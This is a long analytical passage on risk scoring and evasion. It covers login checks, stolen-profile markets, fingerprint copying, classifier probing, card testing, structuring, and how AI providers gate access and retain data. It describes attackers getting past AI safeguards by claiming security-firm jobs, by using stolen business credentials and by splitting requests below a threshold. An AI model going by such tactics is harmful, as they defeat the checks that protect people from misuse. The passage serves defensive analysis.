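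This resembles a login system's step-up check, except that the score compares the user's behavior with that of teenagers rather than with her own past behavior. The model can therefore classify an adult as a teenager even if she has a long, consistent history. The prediction can also change, so ChatGPT may move someone to the teenage version after she has used the adult one for months. OpenAI's descriptions give no error rates, so it is impossible to tell how many adults have to show their faces for each teenager the system protects.

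OpenAI uses history more harshly on its API, where businesses build their own products on its models. The late 2026 version of *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability. Automated systems look for suspicious activity in a customer's traffic. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access to the model.

A business can attach a separate identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization, so one reckless user could cause thousands of others to lose access. This gives the business a strong reason to use identifiers. However, because the business assigns them, OpenAI has to trust that each one represents a different person.

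Customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. For businesses whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the system also blocks individual suspicious requests.

The thresholds work somewhat like the risk budgets in the military schemes, because suspicious requests add up. But OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so a security researcher can't tell how close she is to a suspension.

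### What the user merely says

AI products accept unverified statements more readily when they would reduce a user's access than when they would increase it. A user who tells ChatGPT that she is 15 automatically gets the protections for teenagers, but a user who says she is 30 may get them anyway if her behavior suggests she is younger. Anthropic refuses a request with a stated malicious purpose even from a verified professional, but stating a good purpose doesn't earn anyone a higher tier. This is reasonable because people have little to gain from lying to get less help.

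Linder and colleagues go further and exclude stated purpose from their ratings. That prevents users from getting dangerous help with a false excuse, but it also discards useful evidence. A request becomes more dangerous when the user says she is going to rob her employer, even if its technical content is unchanged. A better rule would count an admission against the user and give an excuse little weight when the possible harm is severe.

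The rule matters only if the model can apply it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of the problem, in which the model was told the user's role and the rules were complete and exact. They took two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each database, from the most senior, which could see everything, to the most junior, which could see only a few harmless tables. An ordinary program worked out which questions each role was entitled to have answered.

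In the one-step version of the test, a model received the question, the role and its permissions, and had to write a database query or refuse. In the two-step version, one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the permissions. The figures below are calculated from the published results for Spider, using instructions that contained no worked examples.

| Model | Forbidden questions allowed, one step | Forbidden questions allowed, two steps | Refusals that were wrong, one step | Refusals that were wrong, two steps |
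|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 42% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 16% | 36% | 9% |

The separate check helped three of the four models stop more forbidden questions. DeepSeek let slightly more through but wrongly refused far fewer questions. Even with the check, every model allowed at least 12% of the questions it should have refused.

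Klisura and colleagues also trained two of the models on examples of correct decisions. The trained version of Mistral-7B allowed only 7% of forbidden questions on new Spider examples. It did much worse on BIRD, whose databases it hadn't trained on. There it allowed 19% of forbidden questions, and 44% of its refusals were wrong.

Longer policies made every approach less reliable. For GPT-4o-mini with a separate check, the F1 score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. F1 combines the share of forbidden questions refused with the share of refusals that were right, and it equals 1 when both are perfect. Developers who try to handle every profession and circumstance by adding another paragraph to the model's instructions may therefore make its refusals less reliable.

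These models were small even by 2025 standards, and current ones would probably do much better. Even so, the program that supplied the correct answers could check a query against a list of permissions without any of these mistakes, so there is still little reason to let a language model make that decision when the rule is exact. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose AI agents do security work to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent takes it, to ask a person about doubtful ones, and to enforce limits on files and network access separately from the model.

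## How attackers learned to pass as trusted users

A system that relaxes its checks for familiar users gives attackers a reason to imitate those users. In the login example, copying the victim's browser details lowers a thief's score from 100 to about 1.1, which is low enough to avoid the step-up check. If the thief also connects through the victim's network, the score falls to 0.003, the same as the victim's, so no threshold can stop the thief without also stopping the victim.

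### Profiles for sale

Genesis Market, an invitation-only criminal site that opened in March 2018, sold what a thief needs to pass as a trusted user. Malware on victims' computers collected passwords, cookies and, for some victims, a browser fingerprint. A fingerprint is a set of details about a device, such as its installed fonts, its screen size and how it draws graphics, that a website can use to recognize it. The market sold each victim's data as a single profile.

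Before paying, a buyer could see which websites the profile had passwords for, the victim's country, and when the malware had first collected the data and last updated it. The buyer then downloaded the data and a Chrome extension that made the buyer's browser look like the victim's. Buyers could also keep live access to the infected computer. KrebsOnSecurity explains that if the victim opened a new account, the new password appeared on the buyer's screen.

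In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi recorded details of 1,193 profiles that sold over 161 days, out of 11,357 on offer. They had joined the market under several identities, using invitation codes from affiliated communities, and written a program to collect the listings. By 2020 the market was offering profiles of more than 260,000 people. Campobasso and Allodi estimated that it sold up to about 700 profiles a day, worth up to $4,000 in total, or roughly $6 each.

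Prices varied with what a profile contained, but even a cheap one could do a lot of damage. In 2021, hackers who stole source code from the games company EA said they had used a $10 Genesis profile to get into a company Slack account. One average fraudulent card payment of €76 would pay for more than ten profiles.

### What happened when the market closed

In April 2023 the FBI and police from more than a dozen other countries seized 11 of Genesis's domain names. By then the market had offered over 80 million stolen credentials from more than 1.5 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police arrested almost 120 users within a day, and the FBI obtained information about some 59,000 user accounts.

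A copy of Genesis Market stayed up on the dark web because its servers were in a country where the police couldn't seize them. But it had fewer users and less stolen data than before, and many criminals suspected that the FBI was running it. The Record's *Suspicion stalks Genesis Market’s competitors following FBI takedown* (2023) also describes the effect on Genesis's main rival, Russian Market, which stopped listing new data on April 4 and started again a week later. By mid-May, Russian Market had about 15% more listings than before the raid. Its data came straight from the malware, without the packaging Genesis had provided, so inexperienced criminals found it harder to use.

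That summer an account that appeared to belong to the operators claimed they had sold Genesis to an unnamed buyer. An analyst quoted in The Record's *Genesis Market sold to anonymous buyer despite FBI disruption* was surprised that anyone would want such a "fully burned brand" and suggested the operators might have staged the sale to escape US sanctions.

The closure seems to have made impersonation less convenient without much reducing the supply of stolen data. The security company Rapid7 still counted Russian Market among the most active markets of its kind in 2025. Police had a similar experience with StealC, a password-stealing malware. They took down its servers in June 2026, but the operators rebuilt them, and by November police had to take them down again. The second operation, which also covered two other kinds of malware, found about 6.4 million stolen logins but led to no arrests,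 according to Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*.

### Copying a fingerprint

Sales figures don't measure how often a bought profile got past a site's checks. Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested the underlying method in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*. Any website a user visits, including a phishing site that imitates a real one to collect passwords, can take the measurements that make up her device's fingerprint. An attacker can then present these measurements from another computer, so sites that rely on fingerprints are wrong to assume that only the user's device can produce them.

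The researchers examined 300 popular websites that ran fingerprinting code and offered a second factor at login. Only 16 used the fingerprint to recognize a returning device, while the others relied on cookies. The 16 included two of the four banks in the sample and four of the eight tax services, so the method was most common on sites where stolen accounts are especially valuable.

Lin and colleagues used their own accounts to log in from a second computer with the right password and a copy of the first computer's fingerprint. They got past the check at ten of the 16 services. Nine of these skipped the second factor. The tenth didn't require one by default but normally emailed the user about a login from a new device, and the copied fingerprint prevented the email. Whether a service resisted the attack depended entirely on how it treated the network address.

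| How the service checked the network address | Services | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted any address in the user's city | 2 | 2 |
| Checked the address, but believed what the request stated about its own origin | 3 | 3 |
| Required an address the user had used before | 6 | 0 |

The three services in the third row relied on an address supplied by the client instead of the one the server observes. When traffic passes through an intermediary, the request can carry a header giving the address it originally came from, but the sender can write anything in that header. The services could fix this by using the address that connected to them.

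The six services that withstood the attack had a stricter rule, but a service that accepts only known IP addresses will often ask honest users for a second factor, because home and mobile addresses change. The rule is also weaker against a thief who still controls the victim's computer, since the thief may be able to send traffic through it. Lin and colleagues tested a phishing attack, in which the attacker has no such access.

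More elaborate fingerprints didn't help. Some sites had the browser draw a hidden image or play a silent sound, because devices do this slightly differently. A site can choose its own image, so a fingerprint recorded for one site may not work on another. But three of the tax services used the default settings of the same free software library, so an attacker could reuse much of a fingerprint recorded for one of them on the other two.

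Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals were already doing this. In a set of phishing sites from 2020 and 2021, 91% of those whose code they could run collected some kind of fingerprint. Most of these sites collected only basic details that may serve other purposes, so that figure overstates the danger. A better measure is how many collected everything a particular target checked. For one vulnerable bank, 74 of 330 phishing sites did, compared with 15 of 768 in the two older sets. Over the same years, phishing against that bank grew steadily, while phishing against another bank, which checked for known addresses, fell sharply in 2020. Attackers may have been choosing the easier target, but with only two banks, the pattern could have other causes.

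After Lin and colleagues reported the problem, the vulnerable bank confirmed it and began working on a fix. One tax service stopped using fingerprints to recognize devices and switched to cookies. A trading service turned on the second factor by default for new accounts but not for existing ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether their report had prompted the last two changes. They recommend that sites combine fingerprints with cookies and address checks, and let users require a second factor at every login. Only eight of the vulnerable services offered that option, and none turned it on by default.

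### Detecting a copied browser

A site can also check whether a browser's reported name and version are correct. Thieves load stolen profiles into modified browsers, which *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi et al., 2024) calls fraud browsers. These can report any name and version, but many don't change the underlying software to match. Each version of a browser offers web pages a slightly different set of built-in functions. If a browser reports that it is Chrome 112 but its functions match those of Chrome 95, the site has reason to suspect fraud.

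Browser Polygraph takes 28 simple measurements, mostly counts of these functions, and sorts browsers with similar results into 11 groups. It then checks whether a browser belongs to the group that its reported name and version imply. A larger mismatch gives a higher risk score. The measurements take about six milliseconds and are too coarse to track people, as only 0.3% of users had a unique set.

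Kalantari and colleagues tried it on about 205,000 logged-in sessions at a large financial company in 2023. It flagged 897 of them.

| Sessions | Share linked to an account takeover within 72 hours |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 0.43% |
| All flagged sessions | 2% |
| Flagged sessions with the highest risk scores | 5.83% |

A takeover was nearly five times as likely when a session was flagged, so the flag is a useful signal. But it would be a bad reason to block anyone, because about 49 of every 50 flagged sessions had no known link to a takeover. Some legitimate browsers also look suspicious on this test. Brave, a privacy-focused browser, identifies itself as Chrome but has somewhat different functions, and a popular privacy extension changes some of the counts.

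The tool also missed about 98% of the sessions linked to takeovers. These made up 0.43% of the data, or about 880 sessions, and the tool flagged about 18 of them. Many of the other thieves may have used ordinary browsers, which it can't detect. In a separate test with four fraud browsers, it caught 41 of 53 test profiles, and between 67% and 84% for each browser. But the researchers chose browsers of the kind it was designed to catch. Some fraud browsers switch to the right underlying software for each profile, and a careful thief can load stolen data into a genuine copy of the victim's browser. Kalantari and colleagues say their method won't catch either technique.

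The tool needs regular maintenance even to catch careless copies. Its model recognized new browser versions correctly for about three and a half months, but the researchers had to retrain it after a Firefox update in October 2023 changed the functions. A site that didn't retrain the model would start flagging honest people who had updated their browsers.

### Getting the user to complete the check

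If the risk score flags an attacker's login and the site asks for a step-up check, the attacker can try to get the answer from the user. A one-time code sent to a phone is safe only if the user never types it into the wrong site. Some phishing sites immediately pass everything the victim enters to the real site. When the real site asks for a code, the fake one does too, and the victim enters it because she expected to be asked for one.

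Codes still stop many attacks. Lin and colleagues cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, in which a second factor on the user's device blocked over 94% of the phishing attempts. They also note that a relayed code gets the attacker in only once. If the service keeps sessions short, the attacker needs a new code for the next visit, while a copied fingerprint can keep working.

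Phishing-resistant keys remove the need for users to notice a fake site. Each key holds a secret that never leaves it, so the user has no code to give away. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the key signs both the challenge and the address of the site the browser is actually visiting. The real site rejects a signature made for a fake address.

The secret can be stored on a separate hardware key or, as a passkey, on a phone or laptop. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so someone who takes over that account may get the passkey too. Hardware keys avoid this problem, but people lose them. If a site lets anyone who reports a lost key log in with a text message, an attacker can use that route instead of the key.

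### Stealing the session

The session cookie that keeps a user logged in is a string of characters that the site accepts from anyone. The security researcher Scott Helme argues that this can make it far more valuable than a password. As he explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), a thief who has the cookie doesn't need to trick the user or defeat her passkey, because the user has already logged in.

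The login score doesn't help either, since most sites calculate it only at login. Lin and colleagues tested one company that repeated its checks during the session. At first, a stolen cookie worked only with the victim's browser details and a network address the victim had used before. Later the company dropped the checks, and the stolen cookie worked from any device and any address. The researchers didn't learn why, but complaints from honest users are one possible reason, since repeated checks inconvenience people whose address changes while they work, such as a commuter on a train.

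Thieves collect session tokens in bulk. In August 2026 someone released data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, and the identity company Okta analyzed it. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the data contained 44,791 tokens of one common type, 555 of which probably gave access to AI services. Okta found another 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but can still present it to the site. On the day of the release, 1,843 tokens of both types were still valid. The great majority had already expired, so short sessions offer protection, though users must log in more often.

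A newer defense, a standard called Device Bound Session Credentials, ties the session to the device. The browser creates a secret key when the user logs in and keeps it in the computer's security chip where possible. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove it still holds the key to get each new one, so a thief who copies a cookie to another computer can't renew it.

This protection was only starting to spread in 2026. Google built it into Chrome and extended it to Macs in August, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*. On September 1 the web-monitoring service Report URI began offering it at every login, and believed it was one of the first sites outside Google to do so, according to Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*. Vercel, which hosts websites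 for developers, was rolling it out in November, according to Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*. Browsers that don't support the standard still get an ordinary cookie. Malware that stays on the victim's computer can also use the session there, so the protection is better at stopping resale of the cookie than at stopping the original infection.

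### Stolen AI accounts

An AI account is worth stealing for the computing time alone, because the victim pays the bill. The data Okta analyzed also contained 24 working API keys for four AI-related services. Losing an API key is usually worse than losing a session cookie, because the key may work for months and programs use it with no person present to pass a step-up check. One defense is to accept a key only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber.

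Stolen business accounts also appeal to attackers because their owners have a history of legitimate work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* disclosed that some of the misuse the company had seen in recent months involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, but it didn't give the number of cases. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains, so Anthropic looks for changes in behavior over time. For that reason, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5.

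Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic holding their data. Under the new arrangement, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of misuse, including stolen credentials. Sending the warnings to the customer's staff makes sense for stolen credentials, because the customer can tell much more easily than Anthropic whether an employee really was working at three in the morning, but it makes less sense if the staff themselves are responsible for the misuse.

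Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention. By the company's reasoning, credentials stolen from those customers would be harder to detect. Anthropic evidently judged that risk acceptable for established businesses, although thieves would want their accounts most.

### False professional claims

An attacker can also pose as a trusted user without stealing anything, by claiming to have the right job. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. A real tester might type the same words, so the model has the same problem as the login system faced with a perfect copy.

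Developers can get around this by checking the claim outside the conversation, as the trusted access programmes do. But a verified account is then worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

This is why OpenAI made hardware keys a condition of trusted access for individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects later logins. An attacker can't easily phish the key's secret or copy it to another device. Members who don't set up a key keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to standard access.

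The requirement is reasonable for security professionals, who can be expected to own such a key or buy one, but it would be much harder to impose on everyone who uses ChatGPT. The key protects only the login. A thief with a valid session token doesn't need it unless OpenAI ties the session to the device or asks for the key again. The key also can't stop a verified user from passing the model's answers to someone else.

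## How attackers learned to stay below the threshold

An attacker who has no stolen profile can change the request itself until it looks harmless. Spammers did this to get past early email filters, which scored a message by its words. They added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Once the filters could detect these tricks, the spammers found new ones.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer profits from each message that gets through, but every change makes the message sell less. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the message is worth. The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. They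 set the value of getting a message through at 20 units and the loss from adding or replacing a word at one unit.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 94 |
| Standard | With added words | 481 |
| Adapted to the spammer | With added words | 93 |
| Standard | Reworded with synonyms | 408 |
| Adapted to the spammer | Reworded with synonyms | 164 |

For each message that looks innocent, the adapted filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer started with ordinary spam and changed it into this message with as little effort as possible.

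The recovery from 481 misses to 93 assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows exactly how the standard filter works, and that the filter's designer knows which kinds of change the spammer can make. Dalvi and colleagues admit that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. When they let the two sides keep responding to each other, the contest never reached a stable outcome. The words that spammers added came to count as evidence of spam, so the spammers switched to others, and the first set then stopped counting as evidence.

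### Probing for the rule

An attacker can exploit a rule without knowing it, though operators who keep their rules secret assume otherwise. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many attempts it would take to get past a filter by trial and error. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can then send any message to see whether it is blocked. The goal is to find a message that gets through and is still close to what the attacker wanted to send, which is much easier than working out the whole rule.

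Their main result concerns linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each signal and compare the total with a threshold. Freeman's login score is one of these, because multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Against a linear classifier, the number of attempts needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of signals, so adding signals slows the attacker but doesn't make success impractical. If the signals can take any value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the message they would most prefer among those that get through. If each signal is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the attacker can find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They can do this even though no known efficient method can always identify which signals matter.

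Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages.

| Words the attacker could change | Median attempts, first filter | Median attempts, second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |

The attack failed at the start in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second. When it worked, the resulting message was usually within 17% of the lowest possible cost. Lowd and Meek chose methods that were easy to analyze, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of the subject to need far fewer attempts.

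Most modern classifiers aren't linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. But Lunghi and colleagues trained a simulated fraudster that also learned only from which payments succeeded, and 97% of its attempts got past a neural network.

The result also assumes that the attacker has unlimited attempts and that the filter never changes. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period, makes both assumptions less realistic. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take more than three months, and by then the operator may have retrained the filter. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in a few hours, so a rate limit on each account gives little protection unless the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

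### Testing stolen cards

Someone who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones the banks have already canceled, but can find out by making a tiny payment with each card. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that cardholders are less likely to notice or report such small amounts.

The cost formula for payments shows why banks would let small test payments through. If troubling an honest customer costs €10, a bank should intervene in a €1 payment only when the probability of fraud is above 91%. That assumes the bank can lose at most €1. If a successful test leads to an €800 purchase, and the bank counts that loss too, the break-even probability falls to about 1.2%.

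Between February and August 2022, Stripe saw a wave of these tests and blocked more than 20 million a day at the peak. Shops pay a network fee on each transaction, so a small shop can go bankrupt within hours. Stripe added dozens of rate limits, which stopped nearly 40 million test payments that year. It also built a model specifically for card testing and had to produce its own labels because the card networks supply none. Stripe reports that these changes halved the number of attacks that got through without increasing false positives. Because it made several changes at once, we can't tell from these figures how much the rate limits contributed.

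Stripe also advises shops to limit how many cards a customer can add to one account and how many new customers can sign up from one internet address. A shop can let the first payment from an address through without a check, then require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, for the next several hours. Limits like these can also catch honest businesses, because a company that retries many failed subscription payments at once can look just like a card tester.

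### Splitting a large request into small ones

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Splitting a deposit into several smaller ones to avoid a report is called structuring. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes fraudsters doing something similar with payments, making many small ones once they learn that a single huge one attracts attention. Both tactics exploit the assumption that a system can judge each transaction alone.

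One fix is to add the amounts together. A US bank must treat a person's cash deposits on the same day as a single deposit if it knows about them all. Another is to punish the splitting itself, as the U.S. Code does in *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which makes it an offense to try to stop a bank from filing a report.

The offense of structuring depends on the person's purpose, which the bank can't see. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 every evening may take in that much each day. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The ruling seriously disrupted prosecutions, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring*, and Congress removed the requirement later that year.

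Even adding up the risk across requests is difficult for an AI developer. Suppose a user sends a model twenty requests, and a classifier correctly estimates that each has a 10% chance of belonging to a harmful project. All twenty would pass a 50% threshold. But if the chances were independent, the probability that at least one request belonged to a harmful project would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

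But requests from one person usually serve a common purpose, so their chances are correlated.

| How the requests are related | Chance that at least one is harmful | Chance that all twenty are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88% | Practically zero |
| There is a 20% chance that ten of them, chosen at random, serve a harmful project | 20% | Zero |
| All serve one project, which has a 10% chance of being harmful | 10% | 10% |

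In every row, each request has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the average number of harmful requests is two. Correlation makes it less likely that the user is doing anything harmful, but more likely that a harmful user gets help with an entire project. If the last row is correct, a developer who suspends the user because of the 88% figure will be wrong nine times out of ten. A developer who judges each request alone will help complete a harmful project one time in ten, which is far too often if the project is a weapon.

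A system can do better if different requests provide separate evidence about the same project. Suppose 1% of users have a harmful project, and a user who sends a certain request has a 10% chance of having one. Users with a harmful project must then be 11 times as likely as other users to send that request. If the next request provides independent evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 55%, which is above the threshold, and a third such request raises it to 93%. But if the next request only rephrases the first, the probability stays near 10%. Adding up the scores can't distinguish someone working on a weapon from a student who keeps asking the same question, so the system has to examine the requests together.

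### Building up trust

Risk scores often fall as a person's record grows, on the assumption that someone who has behaved well will continue to do so. In bust-out fraud, a borrower exploits this by repaying a lender promptly until the credit limit is high, then borrowing as much as possible and disappearing.

Suppose a lender gives new customers a limit of €500 and raises it to €10,000 after a year of prompt repayment. A fraudster who pays €300 in interest and fees during the year, then borrows the full €10,000 and never repays it, gains €9,700. Each earlier repayment was genuine, so the lender would find nothing wrong in the payment history.

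The record is still useful evidence, because most people who repay for a year are honest. But it becomes less useful as the reward for having it increases. A lender who tests a €10,000 limit on records collected when the highest limit was €1,000 may greatly underestimate the danger, because few fraudsters would spend a year earning the right to steal €1,000.

Lenders can raise limits gradually, so that each increase is worth little compared with what it takes to earn it. They can also check a customer again after a sudden change, such as borrowing the maximum on several cards in one week. Linking accounts also matters, because a fraudster running twenty such accounts at once could make €194,000 from the same year of patience.

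An AI developer that relaxed its refusals for accounts with long, clean histories would face the same problem, and the harm might be much worse than a €10,000 loss. Anthropic's hard limits apply even to verified users, so they at least restrict what a patient impostor can gain.

### What the repairs cost in stored data

A simple rate limit requires only a counter for each account. To keep a cumulative total, the operator must also record what each user did, and to link accounts it needs details they share, such as devices, addresses and payment cards. Banks already keep payment records, and a total of cash deposits is a single number. The danger of twenty conversations depends on how their contents combine, which is harder to reduce to a number, so an AI developer has to keep the text.

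In response, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. The rule mainly affected organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to store none of their data, since the company already kept conversations from its consumer plans. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for the rule. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work, and larger operations, such as espionage or extortion, become visible only across many requests.

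Anthropic also says that, by default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each time they look. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These are sensible precautions, but a bank or law firm still has to trust another company with its clients' secrets, and it may first have to notify those clients and rewrite contracts.

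Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop its alternative, a customer-held storage option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can hold the encryption keys and set the rules for access, while Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month earlier, according to The Stack.

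This addresses who holds the data better than it addresses how to link accounts. An attacker might use accounts at several companies, and each company's records would be stored separately. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but doesn't specify whether that includes accounts at different companies. A 30-day record is also too short to reveal misuse that unfolds over several months.

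The arrangement was still incomplete in November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the 30-day rule to Fable 5.2, along with the temporary exemption for eligible customers' own internal business applications. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

### How much of the rule to reveal

If attackers can discover a secret rule by probing, an operator might do better to design a rule that works even when everyone knows it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem. It opens with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to succeed, but if the school announces that it counts books, parents can fill an attic with unread ones.

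Suppose the school wants children whose homes originally had at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more to secure a place. The school can then require 140. A family with 100 books will buy 40 and get in, but a family with 90 would need 50, which is more than it is willing to buy. The rule admits the children the school wants even though parents know exactly how it works.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this approach works well when the cost of changing is "separable", which roughly means that every possible set of features has a value, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their values. An efficient algorithm can then find a rule whose accuracy is as close as the designer likes to the best achievable. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture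 in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, assuming a similar conjecture, that no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments wouldn't improve.

The model assumes that the designer knows what each change costs and that people respond in their own best interest. It also measures success only by accuracy, so it doesn't count the money that the family with 100 books wastes on 40 more. The school's rule would fail if the families it was meant to reject were willing to buy more books than the ones it was meant to admit. This is a serious problem in security, because a thief may gain much more from one approval than an honest user does.

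The theory still helps in deciding what to publish. OpenAI can announce that individuals need an identity check and a hardware key for trusted access, because knowing this doesn't make either one much easier to fake. A list of the phrases that trigger a classifier would be much more useful to an attacker, who can easily reword a request.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. They add that transparency is desirable in itself and that regulations sometimes require it. But they accept that their analysis may show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

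### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tried to hide from users when one of its safeguards was active. The safeguard was meant to prevent people from using the model to develop rival frontier models, for example by building training systems or designing AI chips. Users could see when a hacking or biology request fell back to a weaker model. For AI development requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

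Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard's existence in the 319-page system card but hid when it applied. AI researchers objected within hours, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. The next day, Anthropic apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

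Anthropic explained its original choice of a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

The theory supports part of this argument. Lowd and Meek's attacker needs a clear answer to every attempt, which a refusal provides but a slightly worse reply may not. The change also had a drawback. Anthropic warned Goldman that honest users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

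The case against hiding the safeguard is stronger. A researcher who gets a refusal can report the mistake or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Anthropic relies on users' reports to find false positives, and users can't report the ones they don't notice. The policy also cast doubt on the other 99.97% of traffic, since any poor answer might have been intentional. And the intended targets, AI developers, are unusually good at measuring model performance, so they might have noticed the safeguard before long.

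Critics disagreed about the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends Anthropic's right to keep others from using its model to build competing ones, but calls the original policy a serious mistake. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that one reason was to prevent foreign adversaries from catching up in AI.

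The visible version is close to what banks do. A customer learns that the bank has declined a payment, but not the score or the threshold. That is enough information for an honest person to complain. An attacker gets one answer per attempt, and rate limits and stored records can make those answers hard to collect.

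## What a system does when the score is in doubt

Many requests score too high to ignore and too low to refuse. A system can then ask for more proof, give a weaker service, limit the amount at stake, approve the request and review it later, or refer it to a person.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more proof | Half a minute, or a lockout if she can't supply it | Has to steal the proof or trick the user into giving it |
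| Give a weaker service | A worse answer or fewer features | Loses what only the full service offers |
| Limit the amount | Has to wait for the rest | Needs more time or more accounts for the same gain |
| Approve now, review later | Some privacy, and perhaps an awkward question | Risks punishment, if anyone can identify the culprit |
| Refer to a person | A delay of minutes or days | Has to deceive someone who can ask questions |

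The choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank that caps a doubtful transfer at €500 can lose at most €500, and it may get some of that back. Later review can deter a nurse who would lose her job for snooping, but not an anonymous hacker. It also can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them. Referral works for all kinds of harm, but only for as many cases as the staff can handle.

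### What Google's login checks stopped

The best evidence on asking for more proof comes from Google, which picks a check when a login looks suspicious. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied how well these checks worked against more than 350,000 hijacking attempts. Most came from automated bots, about 51,000 from phishers, and 453 from attackers targeting a particular person. They also studied 1.2 million checks that Google had given to people who were probably honest.

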